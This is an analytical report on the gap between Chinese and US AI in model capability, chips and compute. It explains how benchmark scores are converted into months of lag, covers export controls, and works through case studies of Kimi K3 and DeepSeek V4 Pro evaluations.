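# Forecasting the gap between Chinese and US AI: model capability, chips and computing power

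## The question, the labs and the layers of the technology

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence models. US developers released 45 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 31, while no other country reached ten, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a survey of the whole industry by the research firm Rhodium Group. There is one gap between the two countries' models and another between their hardware, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run those models.

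Careful sources disagreed in 2026 about the size of the model gap. Stanford researchers found in April that it had "effectively closed" (MeriTalk, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the strongest Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind. Estimates of the gap in computing power, or compute, varied more. The national shares cited by Rhodium Group give the US a five-to-one advantage, while an Alibaba engineer quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* put the US advantage between individual labs at ten or even a hundred to one.

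Rhodium Group's survey rates China and the US "at parity" in AI models but finds the US and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. The survey's index is based on market shares, and the text under the "at parity" heading says that Chinese models have trailed US ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. The difference between layers weakens an inference some observers have made, that if Chinese labs can match US models, China must be about to match US chips and computing power too. The inference has some basis, because good models and good chips draw on the same pool of engineers, capital and state support, and Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all the layers of AI technology.

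Many people have a stake in whether the inference holds. Chip sellers gain if it does, because export limits would then reduce US firms' sales without producing a lasting advantage. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to congressional figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

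US labs have reasons both to discount the narrow gap and to emphasize it. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. If that explains the narrow gap, the gap is weak evidence of China's own strength. But US labs can also cite a close rival when they ask Washington for tighter rules. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Beijing calls the accusations baseless and the threats of sanctions "technological bullying". Beijing has every reason to present Chinese industry as beyond the reach of US controls. US officials who defend those controls need the hardware gap to look durable.

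Chinese firms have the most mixed motives. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both want to list on the stock market, and high test scores help with that. Their leaders nonetheless provide some of the clearest evidence against the hardware half of the inference. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap lies mainly in compute, and that Chinese developers were "far from being able to train" a model as big as the largest US ones. This statement doesn't entirely go against his interests, because founders also use investor calls to ask for money to buy compute. Newspapers can have a stake too. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper that published it, the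 *South China Morning Post*. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* warns more generally that neither government, nor the companies under it, has an incentive to disclose its progress or constraints.

### The labs

Three American companies matter most here. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. All three keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to them. Google also designs its own AI chips, which it runs in its own data centres.

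The Chinese labs include DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, first persuaded many people abroad that the gap was small. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad and grew out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 models that Alibaba released from a single Qwen generation in 2024. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and runs the cloud business Volcano Engine. MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes language and video models.

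Most of these Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. However, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models and chips, lists Alibaba's large Qwen3-Max as available only through a paid interface.

### From a model down to the machines that make chips

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, chips process text and other data, compare the model's output with a target, adjust the parameters, and repeat this for weeks or months. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips to train GPT-4, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from IAPS, a Washington policy institute. Running a model, or inference, uses the fixed parameters to answer requests. One answer costs little, but the total cost grows with every user and every step of a long task, whereas a lab pays for a given training run once. Labs also use a lot of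 compute on experiments that the public never sees.

The distinction matters for forecasting because a country short of compute can concentrate what it has on a few training runs, produce models with excellent scores, and still lack the chips to serve those models across its economy. A finished model can also run on another country's hardware. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it ran the model on Nvidia chips.

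An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese counterpart. The arithmetic happens on a piece of silicon called the logic die. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Each stack consists of memory chips placed on top of one another and wired together vertically. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. These details come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

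A process node is a generation of manufacturing technique, which the industry names in nanometres (nm). The number no longer measures any part of a chip, but a lower one generally means that a factory packs transistors more densely and gets more computation from the same silicon and electricity. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic dies of leading AI chips at its 3 nm and 5 nm nodes. Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have built their advanced capacity at 7 nm. Yield, the share of chips that come out free of defects, matters as much as the node, because a factory gains little from a more advanced node if it must discard most of the chips it makes.

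Designing a chip, manufacturing it and building the manufacturing equipment are separate businesses, and each depends on the others:

- **Design.** Companies such as Nvidia draw up the circuit with specialised software, which comes mostly from the US and its allies. They design for one node at one manufacturer, using technical files that the manufacturer supplies, and the work takes a year or longer. A designer that loses its factory cannot simply send the same drawings to another.
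- **Manufacture.** TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. It prints the logic dies, takes delivery of HBM from the memory firms, and joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. Four US designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both HBM and TSMC's main form of this packaging in 2025, by value, according to Epoch AI.
- **Equipment.** Printing a chip takes hundreds of steps and many kinds of machine. The hardest to replace is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which patterns the finest features, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes it.

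Production therefore grows only as fast as the slowest of these links. Extra logic dies can't become finished AI chips if HBM runs short. Owning a factory also doesn't make a country independent of foreign suppliers. SMIC's existing production lines, for example, rely heavily on tools that foreign firms built and maintain.

According to Epoch AI, the United States first used these dependencies against China through controls on particular companies and on manufacturing equipment, and it has broadly restricted advanced AI chips since October 2022. The first broad export controls were meant to restrict China's ability to obtain high-end chips with potential military uses, build supercomputers and make advanced chips itself, according to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*. In 2023 the US government extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, and it later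 barred sales of HBM to China. Policy on finished chips then changed direction more than once. The government restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and partly eased the restriction that year. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the more powerful H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the bureau moved to restrict chips in data centres abroad in November 2026. Until then, Chinese firms that could not legally buy the best processors could rent time on them.

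### Four things called parity

People use "parity" for at least four different conditions, and much of the disagreement over China comes from sliding between them.

*Equal test scores* means that the best models of both countries do equally well on a stated set of tests. *Equal chips* means that one Chinese chip performs as well as one US chip. *Equal national chip output* multiplies performance per chip by the number of chips, so a country can make up for weaker chips by making more of them, provided it has the factories and the electricity. By Rhodium Group's figures, Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computation, though China has spare power. *Equal usable compute* counts all the computing power a country's labs can use, whether the chips are made at home, imported, smuggled or rented abroad. Chips approved for sale count only once they arrive.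 *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, months after the H200 rule changed, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Country A makes 1,000 chips a year, each worth one unit of compute, and keeps them all. Its best model scores 80 on some test. Country B has four versions, each of which matches A in exactly one respect.

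| | Units per chip | Chips made | National output | Net compute from abroad | Usable compute | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 80 |
| B matches test scores only | 0.4 | 250 | 100 | +100 | 200 | 80 |
| B matches chips only | 1 | 100 | 100 | +100 | 200 | 70 |
| B matches national output only | 0.4 | 2,500 | 1,000 | −500 | 500 | 70 |
| B matches usable compute only | 0.4 | 250 | 100 | +900 | 1,000 | 70 |

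Each of these versions is plausible. B can match A's test score with a fifth of the compute if its lab puts most of that compute into one model and borrows published methods, while A's labs divide theirs among rival models, experiments and millions of users. B can design a chip as good as A's but make very few because its yield is poor. It can match A's national output with weaker chips, then sell half of them abroad. Or it can rent nearly all the computing power it needs and still score lower because its labs are less skilled or customers use most of the machines.

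In mid-2026, China was closest to matching the US in the narrowest sense, on test scores alone. Those scores are weak evidence about chip manufacturing, as DeepSeek's case shows. It trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US rules, as Jin and colleagues note. The models' high scores were good evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers could do with American-designed chips, but almost none of what SMIC could make.

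The United States does not lead in national output of AI chips if only domestic production counts. Its companies design most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, primarily in Taiwan. The useful comparison is therefore between China's output and what TSMC and its suppliers make for US designers. Counting only factories in the United States would show a much smaller gap, which is not the gap Chinese labs complain about.

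## Turning benchmark scores into months of lag

Benchmarks use different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. A lead of 39 points on one scale, 18 on another and 460 on a third could all describe the same gap between two models. Analysts therefore convert scores into months, and much of the disagreement about how far China trails comes from which scale and conversion they choose.

### Ratings from votes

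Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If model A has the rating R_A and model B the rating R_B, A's expected share of the votes between them is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. By convention, the 400 sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 200-point lead means odds of √10 to one, or about three to one.

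When Stanford found that the gap had "effectively closed", it put the gap at 2.7 per cent. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by that margin, which puts the Chinese model at about 1,464. The formula converts this 39-point lead into odds of 1.25 to one, so Claude should win about 56 of every 100 votes between the two.

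That is a close contest, but the 2.7 per cent doesn't measure how close, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary and so is the ratio of two ratings. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the same two models would be rated 503 and 464, and the gap would be 8.4 per cent. If it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6 per cent. In both cases, Claude would still win 56 votes in 100.

Percentages also make changes in the gap hard to see. By Caixin Global's figures, DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 per cent in February 2025, which is about 6 points, or 51 votes in 100 for the US model. The gap in points was therefore several times larger in March 2026 than a year earlier, although both percentages are small. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". If that figure comes from the same kind of rating,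 it was not the lowest, since the February 2025 gap was 0.4 per cent.

A 39-point Elo gap means that the higher-rated model is expected to win 56 votes in 100 against the other. *General capability* points out that such a gap gives the chance of beating a particular opponent and means little outside such contests. Converting the gap into months would also require knowing when a US model first reached a rating of 1,464.

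### Weighted averages

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs each model on a set of benchmarks and publishes a weighted average of the scores as its Intelligence Index, on a scale from 0 to 100. The calculation is easy to follow, but the result depends on the weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an independent analysis from July, scaling01 (2026) objected that tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the index, and that the average does not account for how hard each benchmark is. The analyst still found the index useful, but more as a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

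The weights also change between versions. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that version 5 raised the weight of non-public questions to 60 per cent. By the article's count, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind the leader in January 2026 and 18 points behind on 8 December. It attributes the widening partly to the new version and partly to a run of US releases. Separating the two effects requires scores for the old models on the new version.

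Another problem is that points near the top of a scale with a ceiling are harder to gain. Going from 50 to 60 per cent raises a model's odds of success by half, while going from 90 to 95 per cent more than doubles them, even though the gain in points is half as large.

### Scales that estimate difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different papers. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, from the record of who solved what. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

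p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 per cent, and two units to 88 per cent. Nobody observes θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve therefore gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ.

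The formula has the same form as Arena's, with a task in place of the rival model, so CAISI can report ability in Elo-style points. An extra 200 points means about three times the odds of solving a given task, and an extra 400 means ten times. CAISI scores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, a gap of 460 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

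IRT removes some of the arbitrariness of a weighted average, but someone still has to choose which domains to include and how to weight them. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with whole benchmarks, 41 of them in a recent count by Epoch AI, and adds a slope to the formula. Epoch AI models the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D as σ(α(C − D)), where the slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. In Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult benchmarks, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The effect of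 an ECI point on the odds therefore depends on the benchmark. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

The numbers on the ECI scale are also set by convention. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, measures everything else against them, and calls absolute ECI values meaningless. A percentage gap between two ECI scores is therefore no more meaningful than one between two Arena ratings.

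Each score also has a margin of error, which Epoch AI publishes as a 90 per cent interval. Its size depends on which tests a model has taken, because a benchmark gives little information about a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates this effect with a simple model, using the hardest private part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A score of 50 per cent there determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, compared with about 4 points for a score of 95 per cent. This matters most for the newest models, which get nearly everything right on many of the tests.

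Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November the score was 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That month Epoch AI also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The new method cannot handle a perfect score, so Epoch AI enters 100 per cent as 99.9 per cent. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

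### Two lags and four conversions

A lag in months can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level, which anyone with dated scores can calculate. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which requires a forecast. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long to close that gap as the leader took to open it. If the leader is pulling away, the forward-looking lag is longer.

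Even measuring the backward-looking lag takes some judgement, because labs release models every few weeks or months and a Chinese model's score rarely matches an earlier US model's exactly. Analysts deal with this in several ways.

One method is to find the US record-holders that scored just below and just above the Chinese model. Their release dates give a longest and a shortest lag, and interpolating between them gives a single estimate. This method uses only models that exist, but the range can be wide when releases are far apart.

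Another method is to fit a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI draws such lines. scaling01 also prefers them, because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that they can hide a real break in the trend. If a Chinese lab suddenly caught up, the line would take several releases to show it.

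For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score to date and counts the time since the best US score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. The lag grows by one day each day until a Chinese lab sets a new national record, when it can fall all at once.

The last method, which is the quickest to calculate and the easiest to misread, divides the gap in points by the leader's usual rate of improvement. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a 7-point gap converts to a lag of six months.

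### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 worked out its lag within days, before Epoch AI had published a score for it.

The analyst therefore had to estimate the score. One option was to convert K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index, which correlates closely with ECI. A straight line fits badly because the index stops at 100 and ECI has no ceiling. Applying a logit transformation to the index, which turns a percentage into the logarithm of its odds, cut the average error by 37 per cent and gave K3 an ECI of 158.3, with an 80 per cent interval from 154.5 to 162.0. Epoch AI then released some of its own test results for K3, including a weak result on FrontierMath, where K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Using these and Moonshot's published scores, scaling01 computed the ECI directly as 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval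 from 153.9 to 158.2.

That score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. K3 came out 161 days after the first and 133 days after the second, which puts its lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Interpolation gave 5.3 months because K3's estimated score was almost level with GPT-5.3 Codex's. The trend lines for the two countries were 6.1 months apart and never met.

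To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 chose a harder target, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April under Project Glasswing. The Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the launch. The 90 per cent band around the line gives a lag of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Separate trends for the two fastest-improving Chinese labs give shorter central estimates of 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai.

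The target score and the starting date are both less certain than those decimals suggest. Anthropic published a score for Mythos Preview only on its own version of the index, and hugobowne warns in a page of public notes, *Epoch AI*, that the two versions are not directly comparable. scaling01's converted score has a 90 per cent interval of 158 to 166. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February. Counting from then would add about six weeks to the lag, but scaling01 could not confirm that it was the same model.

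The same methods gave very different results on the Artificial Analysis index. K3's bracket was 1.2 to 1.6 months, which matches the time since the releases of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The trend lines were 2.9 months apart, and they cross in late 2027, with China ahead. In the same week, K3 was therefore about six weeks behind on this measure and about five months behind on the other. The choice of measure affected the estimated lag far more than the choice between bracket and trend line.

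scaling01 had argued for ECI before giving these results, and had reasons beyond the answer it produced. However, the estimate rested on a handful of benchmarks, some of them reported by Moonshot itself. Epoch AI's data from 1 September give K3 157.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. That is nearly two points above the July estimate, yet K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models, so the bracket doesn't change.

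### When the frontier jumps

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on ECI, up from the previous record of 169. Epoch AI's September trend line predicted about 168 for that date, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend.

Keeping the Chinese model fixed makes it easier to see how this changes the lag. K3 is still the natural choice because its score of 157.3 is higher than those of the newer Chinese models in Epoch AI's September data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) and DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro (155.2). The table uses each conversion to calculate K3's lag on the day it was released and on the day Fable 5.2 came out.

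| Method | Lag on 16 July 2026 (months) | Lag on 9 November 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest US record-holders below and above | 4.4–5.3 | 8.2–9.1 |
| Interpolation between those two | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Date when the US trend line passed K3's score | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Epoch AI's daily matching | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Points gap divided by 14 a year | 4.4 | 14.3 |

In July every method gave between four and a half and five and a half months, give or take a few days. In November four of them still agreed with one another, and the last was more than five months higher. (With scaling01's July estimate of 155.5 in place of Epoch AI's score, it would have been about 16 months.)

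The estimates from all four date-based methods rose by 3.8 months, the time that had passed. Fable 5.2 did not affect them, because US labs had passed K3's level by March and later releases can't change that date. Dividing points by pace gave a lag of 10 months against the old record of 169 but 14.3 months against the new one, so that estimate grew by more than four months as soon as the record changed.

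Neither answer is wrong, but only the date-based one is a backward-looking lag. The 14-month figure is the time US labs would need, at their average pace since 2024, to get from K3's score to Fable 5.2's, though they actually took less than nine months. The United States had not yet reached K3's level in September 2025, 14 months before November 2026, when its best model on ECI was GPT-5, at 150.

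A forecaster still needs the gap in points, because the follower has to cover it. If Moonshot kept improving from K3's score at the 13.8 points a year scaling01 estimated for the company, it would reach 174 around the end of September 2027, nearly eleven months after Fable 5.2. This forward-looking lag depends on the assumed rate.

Epoch AI's own figures for open-weight models show a similar discrepancy. It finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed models on average. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

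Lags computed from points also call for caution because they depend on the spacing between models, which is less robust than their order. Dates depend mostly on the order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated model quality from benchmark results to measure how fast AI prices were falling. Leaving out benchmarks that might have been in the models' training data barely changed the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But it changed the distances between models enough to shift the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73 decline.

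Date matching has its own weakness, because a small change in a score can cause a large jump in the estimated lag. GPT-5.4 Pro is 1.2 points above K3, just outside Epoch AI's one-point tolerance. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, the two would have counted as equal, and K3's lag at release would have dropped from 4.4 months to 2.8.

### Reporting a lag

Anyone who states a lag, or wants to check someone else's, can go through five steps:

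1. Name the instrument. If several are available, work out the lag on each and don't average them.
2. Give the version of the index or the date of the data, and take both countries' scores from the same version where possible.
3. Give the date for which the lag holds, and name the models compared. A lag from July is out of date by November even if no Chinese score has changed.
4. State the method and the direction, backward or forward. Give the gap in points separately.
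5. Give an interval. The simplest way is to repeat the calculation with the low and high ends of the follower's score.

For K3, the last step changes the lag on 9 November from 8.2 months to 9.1 at the low end of its score and 6.6 at the high end. The true interval is wider because this leaves out uncertainty in the US scores. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 also comes from Epoch AI's November method, while K3's comes from September's, which could change the gap between them by a point or so. A full statement would read: "On ECI, Kimi K3 was 8.2 months behind the US frontier on 9 November 2026 (6.6 to 9.1 months, from the 90 per cent interval on K3's score), using Epoch AI's daily matching and September 2026 scores for K3 and earlier US models. It was about 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's November score." This applies only to K3. By early December the highest-ranked Chinese model on the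 Artificial Analysis index was MiniMax-M4, according to Huxiu, and if a newer Chinese model scores above K3 on ECI, China's lag on that date could be shorter.

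## Checking whether a parity score is real

DeepSeek's own test results for V4 Pro put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Nobody has shown that either set of scores is false. The two organisations used different tests, which accounts for the six-month difference in estimated lag.

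Readers can check a claim of parity by looking at who chose the tests, whether the answers were public, how long the tasks are, how the testers set up each model, and which models the comparison leaves out. The published results often show who chose the tests and whether the answers were public. Identifying the omitted models is hardest, because it depends on what labs keep private.

### Who chose the tests

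When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The analyst scaling01 counted 30 wins for K3 against Claude Opus 4.8, 19 against GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 against Claude Fable 5. Twelve of the benchmarks tested vision, twelve tested agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps), eight tested coding, and only three tested reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 found no tests of cyber security, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics, and nothing on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) K3 needed to reach an answer.

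The mix of tests affects the number of wins because K3 is much stronger in some categories than in others. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists slightly different tests from the ones scaling01 counted. On that list, K3 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of nine coding tests but only one of four reasoning and knowledge tests. If the list had four coding tests and nine reasoning and knowledge tests, the same win rates would give K3 five or six wins out of 13 instead of eight. The number of wins also doesn't reflect their margins. K3 won ProgramBench, a coding test, by 77.8 to 77.6. It won Kimi Code Bench 2.0 by 72.9 to 64.8, but that is Moonshot AI's own test.

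A lab usually picks tests that favor its model, so results that go against the model are stronger evidence than results that favor it. K3 beat Fable 5 on barely a third of the tests K3's maker picked, which is good evidence that K3 was not the best model available in July. Its coding results were strong enough for scaling01 to accept that K3 codes about as well as current US models. The table leaves out too much to support a claim of overall parity.

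CAISI committed to its benchmark suite in advance, so it could not drop a test after seeing the results. The suite could still favour US models, because CAISI chose the domains and gives cyber security a fifth of the total weight, although it already had evidence that Chinese models were weak there. In November 2025, CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8 per cent. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, it scored 40.0 per cent to GPT-5's 73.5 per cent.

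### Whether the answers were public

Once a test's questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or by design. Researchers call this contamination, and the model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. A lab can also train heavily on problems that resemble a well-known test without using the test itself. Testers guard against both by keeping the questions or the answers private.

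CAISI evaluated V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, and two of the benchmarks were not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used the ARC Prize Foundation's "semi-private" set, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen. The scores are percentages, except in the last row.

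| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (imputed) |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
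| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | CAISI's combined scale | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro looks close to GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from open-source software. The GPQA gap is small partly because both models are near the maximum score. V4 Pro misses 10% of the questions and GPT-5.5 misses 4%. On PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, GPT-5.5 leads by 33 to 39 percentage points. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

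V4 Pro's gap with the US models depends largely on those three tests. If we leave them out and weight the remaining three domains equally, V4 Pro averages 84 per cent, Opus 4.6 averages 85 and GPT-5.5 averages 89. That puts V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's own results implied. If we include the three tests and weight all five domains equally, V4 Pro averages 63 per cent, Opus 4.6 averages 71 and GPT-5.5 averages 83.

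The six tests on which DeepSeek's V4 Pro looks close to GPT-5.5 appear to be too easy to separate a good model from the best one. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, also comes within ten points of GPT-5.5 on all six, and it also falls far behind on PortBench and the cyber test. The three hard tests are not all secret, since CAISI drew the cyber tasks from a university's training platform. DeepSeek's scores may also have benefited from training on public answers, but this table can't show that. Either way, near-ties on these six tests are weak evidence of parity.

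CAISI's result has weaknesses too. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI had only promised a fuller description when it published the scores, so a flaw that hurt one model's score more than another's could go unnoticed. But the gap is almost the same size on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a separate foundation. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score, so it probably installed the model correctly.

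The cyber score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the tasks and estimated the full score statistically. Without the cyber domain, GPT-5.5's lead in the simple average falls from 20 points to 15, and V4 Pro still trails Opus 4.6 by six. A better cyber score might therefore shorten the eight-month gap, but it wouldn't bring it back down to two months.

CAISI is a US government body judging a foreign rival, and the release for its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a good reason to look for bias in its numbers. But CAISI has also published results that don't fit that message. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on a mathematics contest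 by 93.1 to 91.8. A second government has also tested V4 Pro on its own tasks, and its results were more favorable to DeepSeek than CAISI's on short tasks and about as unfavorable on long ones.

### How long the tasks are

Differences in reliability are hard to see on short questions. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent. They are two points apart on a one-step task, but on a 50-step task where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds 61 per cent of the time and the second 22 per cent. The effect is usually weaker in practice because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but long tasks still tend to widen the gap between models.

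The British tests compare the two kinds of task directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of the four-to-seven-month figure that the press applied to Chinese models in July 2026. But the figure covers only cyber skills and compares open-weight models with closed ones, and AISI warns against drawing inferences about other abilities. Both open models in the comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were Chinese, though.

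AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and a smaller set of "ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must work through in many steps. GLM-5.2 matched the best US models of four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the ranges it matched a US model from almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and on the main range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

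Both results were better than in 2025, when AISI found open models six to ten months behind. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skill or because it loses track of a long plan. That distinction matters more for a forecast than for most purposes, since a general weakness at long tasks would also show up in software and research.

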